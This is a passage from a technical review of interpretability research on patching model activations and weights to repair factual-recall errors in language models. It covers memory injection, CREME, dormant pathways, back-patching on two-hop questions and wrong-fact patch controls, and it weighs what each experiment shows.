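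In OpenAlpaca, the injection worked best at layer 26, the last layer. At most one MLP remains after it, which leaves almost no room for a second step of recall. The injection more likely affects the output directly. If "Reef" and "Australia" have similar vectors in the output matrix, adding the vector for "Reef" also raises the logit for "Australia". The injection still nearly doubled the probability of the correct answer on the intended questions.

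Even when a model completes the second step, a successful injection shows only that it can use the bridge entity once someone supplies it. The model may have failed to recall the entity, or recalled it too weakly or too late to use. Injecting the name would help in all these cases.

### Copying from the second step into the weights

Li and colleagues developed a repair called CREME, which permanently changes the model's weights. They chose questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. For example, LLaMA-2 answered "France" when asked for the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator was the American writer Edgar Allan Poe.

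They first looked for the components that could repair such errors by copying component outputs from a donor run, which contained only the second step, into the failed two-step run. For the Dupin question, the donor prompt would be "The nationality of Edgar Allan Poe is". Copying the attention output at the final position had the largest effect, around layers 18 and 19.

CREME then makes this patch permanent. An attention layer ends by multiplying a vector by an output matrix. Let k be the vector that enters this matrix at the final position in the failed run, and let v be the vector that leaves it at the final position in the donor run. CREME changes the matrix so that it turns k into v, while changing its effect on other inputs as little as possible. The main experiments edit six neighbouring layers this way.

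Li and colleagues point out that CREME, unlike ROME, doesn't require the correct answer. The researcher doesn't have to supply it, though they do have to know the bridge entity. But v may still contain the answer, because it comes from a run in which the model answers a question whose correct answer is also "the United States", and from layers where attention may already be retrieving it.

Asking the model other questions partly tests whether an edit only inserted the answer. After an edit based on the country of Dupin's creator, the model changed its answer about the city where his creator died from "Paris" to "Baltimore, Maryland". An inserted "United States" might have favoured American cities in general, but it could hardly have selected Baltimore. The edit must have supplied information about Poe, or helped the model retrieve it, and the model then completed a different second step,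 from Poe to the city where he died.

Across the dataset, LLaMA-2's accuracy rose from 6.3% to 18.3% on rephrasings of the edited question, and from 29.9% to 38.3% on questions that shared only its first step. If v held only the bridge entity, both groups should gain about equally. The larger gain for rephrasings, which share the edited question's answer, is consistent with the edit partly inserting that answer. But rephrasings also resemble the edited question more closely, so they are more likely to trigger the edit. It would help to separate these explanations by measuring whether the edited question's answer also became more likely on questions that share only the first step, but none of the paper's four main measures does this.

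Memory injection seems to have promoted its answer everywhere, but CREME did not. On unrelated questions, the probability of CREME's answer rose by 86% from 0.3%, which left it below 1%.

A second example shows how little we can learn about the cause of an error from a successful repair. Asked for the capital of the country of which the musician Sven Väth is a citizen, LLaMA-2 answered "Germany". It had found the bridge entity but had not completed the second step. Li and colleagues found this kind of error in 36% of the 200 two-step questions they examined, and they attribute it to the bridge entity appearing too weakly in the middle layers. In the Dupin case, by contrast, they think the model took a shortcut from the detective to his nationality. CREME corrected both errors. The donor run has already completed the second step, so its state would presumably help whether the model had lost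 the bridge entity or had failed to go beyond it.

Their best evidence that the bridge entity matters comes from an experiment that erased the entity rather than repairing recall. They altered the state at the final position so that the logit lens no longer showed the entity. When they did this in layers 15 to 20, the correct answer became less likely, while erasing random tokens had almost no effect. This suggests that the models use the bridge entity to answer two-step questions, but it doesn't show that a weak bridge entity causes the failures.

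### Routes that the model doesn't normally use

Memory injections and CREME insert information at a place where the model might plausibly use it. A learned patch can also work through a component that plays no part in the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patches that change a state along only one direction. If v is a vector of length 1, such a patch replaces the recipient's value along v with the donor's and leaves everything else alone:

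h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Researchers can find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended.

Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to pairs of facts that GPT2-XL recalled correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They wanted a patch from the Colosseum prompt to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such a patch turns a right answer into a wrong one, but it raises the same question as a repair does, of whether a successful patch locates something the model uses.

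They patched the activations inside an MLP layer, just before its output weights. An MLP expands its input vector and then compresses the result. In GPT-2 Small, the output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the inner activation have no effect on the MLP's output. The learned direction typically combined a component from these dimensions with one that does affect the output.

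Patching along the learned direction often changed the fact the model gave. The effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the unread part of the direction and patched along the rest. Patching the MLP's entire inner activation, rather than one direction in it, also had a negligible effect.

A small network that they describe explains how this can happen. It has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

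h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Unit 1 holds the input, but its output weight is zero. Unit 2 would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only unit 3 therefore determines the output. In the analogy to a language model, units 1 and 2 stand for the MLP, and unit 3 stands for the route around it through the residual stream. The recipient input is 1 and the donor input is 5.

| What is patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
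|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The whole MLP, units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the recipient's value along v is 1/√2 and the donor's is 5/√2. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, which raises each of the first two units by 2. Unit 2 now has a value it never takes in an ordinary run, and it raises the output by 4. The patch uses the information in unit 1 to activate unit 2. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

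The real MLPs show the same pattern as the table. Removing the unread part corresponds to patching unit 2 alone, which has no effect because unit 2 has the same value in both runs. Patching the whole MLP also has no effect, because the relevant information travels by a different path.

Makelov and colleagues argue that dormant pathways should be common because any MLP between two components that exchange information through the residual stream can read that information and write to the direction that later components use. For the task of completing "John gave a book to" with the right name, they found a working direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so that direction can hardly reflect something the model learned to do in that layer.

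### The link to rank-one editing

The dormant pathway could also explain why ROME can change a fact at nearly any layer, as Hase and colleagues found. ROME makes a rank-one edit, which adds a single product of two vectors, a and b, to an MLP's output weights. For an inner activation x, the edit adds (b · x) a to the MLP's output. A patch along v adds (v · x′ − v · x) W_out v, where x′ is the donor's activation and W_out is the MLP's output weights. Both add a fixed vector in proportion to the activation along one direction.

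Makelov and colleagues show that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit, with the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. Making this edit permanent in GPT2-XL gave nearly the same predictions as the patch. They also did the reverse, closely approximating ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with a slightly more general intervention along one direction. When they removed the unread part of that direction, the intervention's success score fell below 0.001, where 1 means complete success.

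An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer at a layer that never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

### The reply and what remains disputed

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several developers of DAS reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test of removing the unread part can also reject a genuine direction. Their example is unit 3 in the small network, with all three units treated as one layer. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the part of a direction that points along (0, 2, 1) affects the output. Removing the unread part of unit 3's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

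The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for patching along a direction requires, raises the output to 5. Rescaling therefore makes the loss smaller, contrary to the claim in the reply. But the direction through the dormant unit also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in the whole layer affects the output. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in a network this small, with or without rescaling.

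Wu and colleagues' more general point, which does not depend on the example, is that activations from real inputs usually vary partly along directions that later weights ignore. A genuine direction may therefore also have a component that those weights ignore. Losing the effect when that component is removed is reason to suspect that the direction is not genuine, but does not prove it. This objection to the test does not affect the separate evidence from the failure of the whole-MLP patch and the success with random weights.

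Wu and colleagues also question the strength of the results on the name-completion task. Patching the learned direction in the MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the logit difference, by 46.7% on average. Without the unread part of the direction, the reduction was 13.5%. But the full patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share such a task, so a single one that removes nearly half the preference is important.

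On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions would succeed under these conditions, because the patch only has to "return the answer" of the donor prompt. They would expect a meaningful direction to also work on facts it was not trained on.

This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it also supports caution about repairs. If a patch trained on one fact can succeed just by returning that fact's answer, its success is little evidence of how the model recalls the fact, whether or not one calls the result an illusion.

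The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLPs, but the two sides still dispute whether they belong in an explanation of the model. An MLP might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, and a patch along one direction would then reveal one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP where such a direction exists, but they admit that they have no agreed standard for what counts as the true explanation.

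Their practical advice is to patch the residual stream, because all information at a position has to pass through it. In the name-completion task, a direction learned there kept most of its effect without the unread part (127.5%, down from 140.7%), and patching the whole state gave a similar result (123.6%). For repairs of factual errors, this advice involves a trade-off. Because everything passes through the residual stream, patching it at the final position leaves little room for dormant pathways, but a late enough patch there is sure to insert the answer.

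### Why a possible answer insertion is not an actual one

Showing that a state could carry the answer does not show that the patch worked by delivering it. Patching is guaranteed to succeed only when it uses a complete set of states. Patching a single state from the middle layers can fail, as it did in most of Akarlar's trials.

A state can also contain the answer without the model using it. In the small network, patching the whole MLP puts the donor's value of 5 into unit 1, but the output remains 1. A researcher who examined only the patched state would find the donor's answer there and could wrongly conclude that it affected the output. Likewise, a state that holds "Rome" may hold other information, such as which relation the question asks about, and the later layers may use that instead.

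When a researcher repairs an error that the model made on its own, the donor and recipient runs usually have the same correct answer. The model will output "Buddhism" whether it takes the word from the donor's state or recalls it from the subject in its own prompt, so the successful repair doesn't show which of the two happened.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by disabling the attention heads that normally extract the answer, as Lu and colleagues did after adding their recall vector. They can also choose a donor run whose answer differs from the recipient's. The model should then output the donor's answer if the intervention inserted it, but the correct answer for the recipient's subject if the intervention repaired recall.

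## Back-patching on two-hop questions

Most of the repairs described so far insert a state from outside the failed run, so that state may contain information the model had not computed itself. Back-patching uses a state from the failed run. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested it on questions that require two facts and found that it could correct 66% of the errors in one model. They concluded that the models had started looking up the second fact too late. Although the researchers don't give the model the answer, the answer can still affect the result, because the copied state may already contain it and because the researchers use it to decide which patches count as successful.

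### The questions and the patch

"The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is a two-step, or two-hop, question like those in the tests of memory injection and CREME. Its bridge entity is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models.

A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question without taking both steps, for example by naming a famous spouse. So for each model they removed the questions it still got right without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). This left between 70,334 and 74,056 questions per model. From these they selected the questions a model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own, such as naming the performer of "Imagine" and the spouse of John Lennon. They sampled at most 50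 of these failures for each type of bridge entity, which gave 202 to 595 per model.

Back-patching runs the same prompt twice. In the first run, the researcher records the state at one token after a later layer, for example layer 20. In the second run, the researcher overwrites the state at the same token after an earlier layer, for example layer 5, with the recorded state and lets the model continue. The information in the recorded state then passes through layers 6 to 20 a second time.

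Biran and colleagues back-patched once at the last token of "Imagine" and once at the final token, "is". They counted a question as corrected if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with L layers has L(L−1)/2 such pairs.

| Model | Layer pairs | Failures tested | Corrected at "Imagine" | Corrected at "is" | Answer readable at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 351 | 41% | 42% | 47% |
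| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 413 | 32% | 36% | 33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 371 | 39% | 47% | 40% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 595 | 57% | 58% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 202 | 66% | 56% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 372 | 63% | 62% | 52% |

### The explanation that the second step starts too late

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, which has a model describe one of its own states in words, to see when each entity appears. The bridge entity usually became readable at "Imagine" in the early layers, and the answer became readable at "is" later. In the failures of LLaMA 3 8B, for example, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average and the answer at layer 17.2. If the fact about Lennon's wife is stored only in layers before "Lennon" becomes available, the model can't use it. A back-patch returns the state to earlier layers, which may still have the fact.

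The timing evidence for this is mixed. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, which fits, and the gap in LLaMA 3 8B was three layers. But it appeared slightly earlier in failures in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, for which they trained small models from scratch. They gave an eight-layer model 40,000 invented facts and many two-hop questions that combined them. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions, so the model saw those facts only on their own. It learned to answer new two-hop questions when one of these facts was the first hop, but failed when one was the second.

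The lower layers had formed the bridge entity correctly. Zhang and colleagues replaced its state with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity, and by the end of training the model usually still gave the right answer. The donor prompt stops at the bridge entity, so its state should not have favoured the final answer. The problem was in the upper layers, which had learned only to convert an answer into output, because on single-fact questions the lower layers had already found the answer.

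Zhang and colleagues then trained a version that runs the same layers twice, so that the second step can use the same weights as the first. Accuracy on the two failing kinds of question rose from near chance to 97% and 84%, and the same design reached 79% and 66% on questions in ordinary English. They did not pick a layer pair for each question or take any answer from another run. The experiment shows that a mismatch between layers can cause two-hop failures. It is weaker evidence about large pretrained models, which are presumably trained on many facts in more varied contexts than a single bare statement.

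### An answer found but not used

Patchscopes also found the correct answer at the final token in 33% to 65% of the failed cases (last column of the table). In those runs the model had apparently reached the correct answer, such as "Yoko Ono", and then output something else. If so, the second step had started early enough to succeed. The back-patch may have worked by putting that answer back into the residual stream at a low layer, which left more layers for it to become the top prediction. That would be answer insertion, with the inserted answer taken from the failed run itself.

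The layers where patching worked in LLaMA 2 13B are consistent with this. Patches at the final token worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers into the lower ones. Biran and colleagues place the second step in the upper layers.

The range of 33% to 65% is a loose measure, though, because Biran and colleagues inserted each state at every layer of the describing prompt, sampled three descriptions each time and counted a single mention as a hit. The method also misses answers. When a run ended correctly, the state at the final token must have held the answer by the top layer, yet Patchscopes found it in only 71% to 86% of these runs.

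Biran and colleagues also do not report whether back-patching corrected the same failures that had a readable answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, patches at the final token corrected 47% of failures, but only 40% had a readable answer, so at least 7% of failures were corrected without a readable answer. Three other models also had more corrections than readable answers. In some of these cases, the answer may have been present in a form that Patchscopes missed.

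Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that nothing in the patch comes from a correct run. Memory injection and CREME require the researcher to know the bridge entity, but the researcher can construct a back-patch without knowing the entity or the answer. If the state contained "Yoko Ono", the model had derived it from its own stored facts.

This is a good reply to the suspicion that the patch added outside knowledge. But the filtering had already established that the model could recall both facts, and the open question is why it failed to combine them. The model may start the second step too late, in which case it needs access to the same facts in its later layers. It may also finish the second step but rank another answer higher, which is a fault in how it selects among candidates. Back-patching could correct either error.

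It also isn't obvious why re-entering the answer would lead the model to give the right answer the second time. Near the top of the model, the state favours the wrong answer that the model is about to give, so a patch from there would re-enter the wrong answer along with the right one.

### The best of several hundred patches

The scoring rule makes the success rates hard to interpret. If each of n patches has an independent chance p of producing the right answer, the chance that at least one does so is

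P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a patch only disturbs the run, and the disturbance produces the right answer by chance once in a thousand times. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later source layer and an earlier target layer, so the chance that at least one pair produces the right answer is 1 − 0.999^496 ≈ 0.39, if the pairs are independent. The actual rates for LLaMA 2 7B were 41% and 42%.

Real patches are not independent, since moving a state from layer 20 to layer 5 has much the same effect as moving it there from layer 21. But even if the 496 pairs amount to only 20 independent attempts, a 2% chance per attempt gives P = 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33. Biran and colleagues report no patches that use noise or states from other prompts, so the real chance rate is unknown. Still, the number of attempts can't explain all the differences between models, because LLaMA 3 70B has more than six times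 as many pairs as Pythia 6.9B and does no better overall.

Biran and colleagues report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, which the same rule explains. A correct answer counts as kept if just one of the hundreds of layer pairs leaves it intact, and moving a state down by a single layer will often change very little. The figure doesn't measure how many correct answers a typical patch would spoil.

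A user who doesn't know the answer has no way to pick the right pair. Biran and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that back-patching is not yet a practical method for that reason. The gains are much smaller when researchers don't choose a new pair for each question:

- **One pair for all questions.** Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, moved states from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B and trained a classifier to choose the tokens. It chose nearly all of them. Accuracy on 1,024 two-hop questions rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, compared with 27.44% when the model reasoned in writing first.
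- **One setting per model and task.** Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, back-patched the image tokens of models that accept both pictures and text. The best setting raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 to 2.4 points on questions about facts.

Jan and colleagues found a gain equal to about 6% of the questions the model had got wrong, compared with 42% for the same model under the any-pair rule. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the rule, because Jan and colleagues didn't check that the model knew both facts, and they subtracted the correct answers that the patch made wrong.

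Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether an extra pass through the layers helps regardless of what the state contains. They back-patched text versions of the same questions, and the gains were smaller than with the image versions in about 79% of cases, so the extra computation doesn't seem to explain most of the benefit for images.

### A control with weekday questions

A more direct control compares a back-patch with a state from another prompt, inserted at the same layer. Serval (2026) ran this comparison in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* on SmolLM3-3B, a small language model with 36 layers. The questions ask which weekday it will be after a shift of a given number of days. The model answers 96% of questions correctly with one shift and 36% with two, compared with 14% for guessing.

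Serval tried 78 layer pairs at the final token and kept the two that did best. The control state came from a prompt with a different answer. The table gives the back-patch's accuracy minus the control's, in percentage points.

| Run | Questions | Layer 16 to 13 | Layer 19 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, used to select the pairs | 210 | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| Second | 420 | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third, original questions | 210 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
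| Third, fresh questions | 420 | +8.6 | −1.0 |

A researcher with only the second run would have picked layers 19 and 10, but that pair's advantage disappeared on new questions. Serval concludes that effects of this size are not a reliable sign of where a model computes the second step. That seems fair for 19 to 10 but a little too strong for the other pair, which beat its control in all four series and had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero in both parts of the third run.

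However, beating the control does not show that the back-patch repaired the model. Accuracy with the back-patch was between 33% and 40% in the first two runs, close to the 36% that Serval reports with no patch. At least part of the back-patch's advantage probably comes from the control state lowering the model's accuracy.

The small gain from back-patching layer 16 to layer 13 doesn't seem to come from inserting the answer. In one-shift questions, Serval found that states copied from other prompts had no effect on the answer before layer 22, which suggests that the final token doesn't hold a usable answer at layer 16. But when Serval inserted, at layer 28 or above, a state from a one-shift question with the same correct answer, accuracy on bare two-shift questions rose from 32% to between 94% and 96%.

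The weekday test shows that a layer pair can look good in one run and fail in the next, which the original experiment could not detect. It doesn't refute Biran and colleagues' explanation, however, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Weekday questions have only seven possible answers, so ten independent random guesses would include the right one 79% of the time, and the any-pair rule would be almost worthless. A disturbance is much less likely to produce the right name by chance on questions about spouses. Counting forward through the week may also use different parts of the model from recalling facts about people. Finally, Serval measured accuracy on all questions together in a single 3-billion-parameter model, whereas Biran and colleagues scored failures separately from correct answers in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

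### Weak recall as a rival explanation

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that models resolve the bridge entity before the answer. The study applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three or four hops. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

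They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects one. On this account, a two-hop failure can happen because the early layers recalled the answer too weakly. Back-patching would then help by strengthening that early signal, whether or not the second step started late.

Liu and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did no back-patching themselves. Their evidence is also weakest for two-hop questions. On average, the bridge entity still comes before the answer in these questions, but the answer came first in 37.2% of those where Patchscopes could read both entities. For four-hop questions, this share rose to 69.8%.

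Early layers are hard to interpret because Patchscopes often produces common names there, which may match an entity by accident. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of descriptions least similar to the questions, the gap on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. Their intervention results don't clearly support the reversal either. Corrupting early states at the last few tokens had a strong effect in GPT-J but a much weaker one in Llama 3, the model where the average order reversed.

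Still, the study weakens one defence of the original diagnosis, that the patched states hold "John Lennon" but not yet "Yoko Ono". The defence draws on results from LLaMA 2 13B, in which patches at "Imagine" worked best with states from the lower layers, where the bridge entity appears. But "spouse" comes before "Imagine" in the prompt, so the model can begin the second step at "Imagine". Liu and colleagues often found final answers readable at the last token of the subject, sometimes within the first few layers.

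### States from a model that answered correctly

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) make a similar diagnosis for questions about pictures, but their repair does use states from a successful run. A model given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier must recognise the glacier before it can recall that it is in Argentina. Of 14 models that accept images, 11 were worse than a text baseline at recalling facts about pictured entities. The baseline was the text-only model each was based on or, for models trained on images from the start, the same model given the entity's name in text.

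Venhoff and colleagues suspected that three models from the LLaVA family recognise the entity only after the early MLP layers. Classifiers trained on the models' states support this. They could identify the pictured object reliably only from the middle layers onwards in the LLaVA models, but from the first layers in two other models that had lost little or no accuracy.

For the repair, Venhoff and colleagues gave the text-only model the entity's name, recorded its early MLP outputs at the name's tokens, and inserted them into the image model's early layers. They tested this on 100 questions per model that the text-only model had answered correctly and the image model had not. The repair corrected 35% on average, while back-patching with fixed ranges of layers corrected 13%.

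The larger figure depends on two choices that favour success. First, an image has no tokens that correspond to the entity's name, so the researchers used gradients to choose a position for each question. They picked the one where the inserted outputs would most favour the text-only model's answer, which was always correct. Second, they reported the best result from several layer ranges. With randomly chosen positions, the repair corrected 16%.

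Although the donor run was correct, the inserted outputs probably didn't single out the answer. In the text prompt that Venhoff and colleagues give for their benchmark, the entity's name comes before the question. A model's state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so MLP outputs recorded at the name can't depend on which fact the question asks for. They may well include "Argentina" among other facts about the glacier, since early MLP layers add such facts to the subject's vector, according to Geva and colleagues. The patch could therefore have identified the entity for the image model, or supplied facts that the model would otherwise have had to retrieve. Venhoff and colleagues report no patch from a different entity, and their other comparisons don't separate these two possibilities.

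## Patching in a different fact to see which answer comes out

Venhoff and colleagues inserted outputs recorded for the same glacier the question asked about, so "Argentina" was the right answer whether the patch delivered it or the model recalled it. A wrong-fact patch, which copies a state from a run about a different fact, can separate these possibilities. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Islam" when asked for Thailand's main religion but correctly answers "Catholicism" when asked for Italy's, and a state from the Italy run is copied into the Thailand run. If the patch inserts an answer, the model should now answer "Catholicism". If the patch repairs recall by supplying something both questions need, such as the relation, the model should look up Thailand and answer "Buddhism".

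If the patch works by generic disruption, the choice of donor should make no difference. A state from a run about Italy or India, or random numbers of the same size, should correct the error about equally often. If the patch repairs the recall mechanism, any donor that supplies the missing condition should also produce "Buddhism", but noise should fail because it lacks that condition. The researcher therefore has to test noise as well to distinguish the two explanations.

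The researcher also has to count both the donor's answer and the recipient's. Suppose that wrong-fact patches correct only 5 of 100 errors. The other 95 runs may have produced the donor's answer, which suggests insertion, or the original wrong answer, which means the patch did nothing. A score based only on the recipient's answer is the same in both cases. Work that maps recall often fails to separate a repair from a patch that did nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives the usual interpretation that if a patch from "The Eiffel Tower is in" leaves the answer to "The Colosseum is in" at "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. However, a repaired model would also answer "Rome".

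### When the state carries the subject

Even when the model gives the donor prompt's answer, that doesn't prove the patch inserted the answer itself. If a patch from the Colosseum prompt makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, the patched state may have contained "Rome", or it may have contained "Colosseum", from which the later layers recalled Rome. Geva and colleagues found "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" among the top tokens in GPT-2's state for "Iron Man", and a state like that could help answer many different questions about its subject.

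If a model fails because its state for Thailand lacks the needed information, only a state about Thailand can repair the error. Patching in a state about Italy will make the model answer about Italy, even though the diagnosis is right. A correct answer from a wrong-fact patch is therefore good evidence of repair, but getting the donor's answer doesn't refute the diagnosis that the original state lacked the information.

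To separate the subject from the answer, the researcher can change the relation too. Take a state from "The Colosseum is in" and patch it into a prompt that asks when the Louvre was built. Each thing the state might supply now leads to a different answer:

| What the patch supplies | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The donor's answer | Rome |
| The donor's subject | About AD 80, when the Romans completed the Colosseum |
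| The donor's relation | Paris |
| None of these | About 1190, when work on the Louvre began |

The test has to check which year comes out, because both subjects have one. The position of the patch also matters. A state at "Colosseum" comes before the words "is in", so it can't have singled out the location. It may still hold "Rome" and "80" among other facts, which could leave the model less to recall than the table suggests. A state at the final "in" is computed from the whole question and may already hold the answer.

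He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, checked this kind of test on small networks whose workings they knew. In each network, one part stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. In the recipient's input, Jeff holds the football, and the stored locations are the room for Jeff and the hospital for Bill. In the donor's input, Bill holds it instead, and his location is the kitchen. If the message between the two parts already contains the final answer, patching in the donor's message should produce "kitchen". If it contains only "Bill", the recipient's second part should look up his location and produce "hospital". He and Wu built two networks to work each way, and the test identified the correct mechanism in all 4,096 cases.

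They also trained two networks that differed only in their training data. When the donor's answer and the looked-up answer were the same, patching moved both networks to that answer every time. When the two answers differed, one network gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the looked-up answer in all 512. A patch can therefore succeed every time in two networks that use the patched state differently.

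### Where the relation, the subject and the answer take effect

In large language models, the outcome depends on the layer and position of the patch. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) patched the final position of prompts that mostly contained the information needed, such as a short story followed by a question, and scored three answers. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, patches before layer 13 changed nothing. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the recipient's story, and patches after layer 27 made it give the donor's answer. The middle-layer result was strong in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they studied. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports the same order for questions about pictures, with the donor's question taking effect in earlier layers and the donor's answer from layer 30.

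Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, ran a similar test on stored facts in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, the recipient prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor prompt asks for the language of Japan. If the model still answers "Paris" after a patch at the final position, the patch had no effect. "French" means the patch carried the donor's relation, and "Japanese" means it carried the donor's answer. Answers of the "French" type dominated in the middle layers. At the best layer in each model, 79% to 86% of the patches applied the donor's relation to the recipient's subject, and at most 11% copied the donor's answer. The donor's answer took over in later layers, at layer 18 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

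After the late patch, the model answered a question about capitals with "Japanese". If the patch had carried only Japan, the model should have answered "Tokyo". The late state therefore held either the answer or the donor's whole question, which also determines the answer. Agarwal instead describes the result as the entity winning over the relation.

Patching at the subject's own tokens is more likely to produce the Colosseum's date. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, took subject states from prompts about an unrelated relation and inserted them in layers 0 to 14 of two 32-layer models. In 92% to 97% of cases, the model then answered the recipient prompt's question about the donor prompt's subject. The result was similar when the subject came before the relation, so that the subject's state could not depend on the donor prompt's question.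 When they instead replaced late-layer states at the final position, the model gave the donor prompt's answer at least 99% of the time.

A changed answer can overstate how well a subject's state transfers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, compared such transfers with the effect of changing the name in the prompt. Replacing the program SLIB with JDeveloper, for example, should favour "Oracle Corporation" when the question is about the developer and "Java" when it is about the programming language. In Llama-3.2-1B, they recorded the change from replacing the name in questions about one relation and added it to a question about the other. This gave 49% less error than predicting no change, but the transfer mainly reproduced a shift that both questions shared. On the part specific to each relation, it was 11.4% worse than predicting no change.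 The scored answers were very unlikely to begin with in these small models, so the result may not hold where recall is strong. It suggests that a patched subject can promote an associated word without the model properly answering the question.

Chen and colleagues measured shifts in the probabilities of fixed answers, and the other experiments changed answers that the models could already give. These experiments show where a patch is likely to insert an answer, but none corrected a recall failure.

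### Fictional capitals and a request that fails

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, used wrong-fact patches to correct a failure. They invented 2,000 countries and their capitals so that the models could not have learned any of the pairs in pretraining. They trained the 24-layer Pythia-410M on 1,000 of the facts and then on the other 1,000, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." On 300 facts from the second set, the model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right capital when prompted with "- Capital of X:".

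The model had clearly learned the facts. A second model trained on the first 1,000 facts in five different forms and then had exactly the same training on the second 1,000. It answered 97.7% of the list-style requests, although neither stage of training included that form.

Jang and colleagues suspected that the failure came from the state at the last position before the answer, which they call the context state. They replaced the state at the colon in the failing request with the state at "is" in a successful one, and counted how often the model generated the capital of the country in the failing request. The donor prompt, which supplied the replacement state, was a statement about the same country, a statement about another country's capital, or a prompt about currency or population. They also used "The weather today is", which names no country, and random vectors of matching size. Layer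 0 means the state before the first layer processes it.

| Donor | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.779 |
| Different capital | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.701 |
| Currency | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.934 | 0.757 |
| Population | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| No country | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.543 | 0.018 |
| Random vector | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

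The comparison between the first two rows is strong evidence against answer insertion. A state from a run about another country might contain that country's capital, but it can't contain the recipient's. If the patch worked by inserting an answer, accuracy should have collapsed with the different-fact donor. At layer 4, it fell only from 0.963 to 0.951. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was slightly higher with the different-fact donor (0.965) than with the same-fact donor (0.962).

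A general push towards capitals can't explain the result either, because the model had to choose the right name from 2,000. The results with random vectors are evidence against generic disruption. The country appeared in the recipient's prompt, and the model must have used it to retrieve the capital from its own weights.

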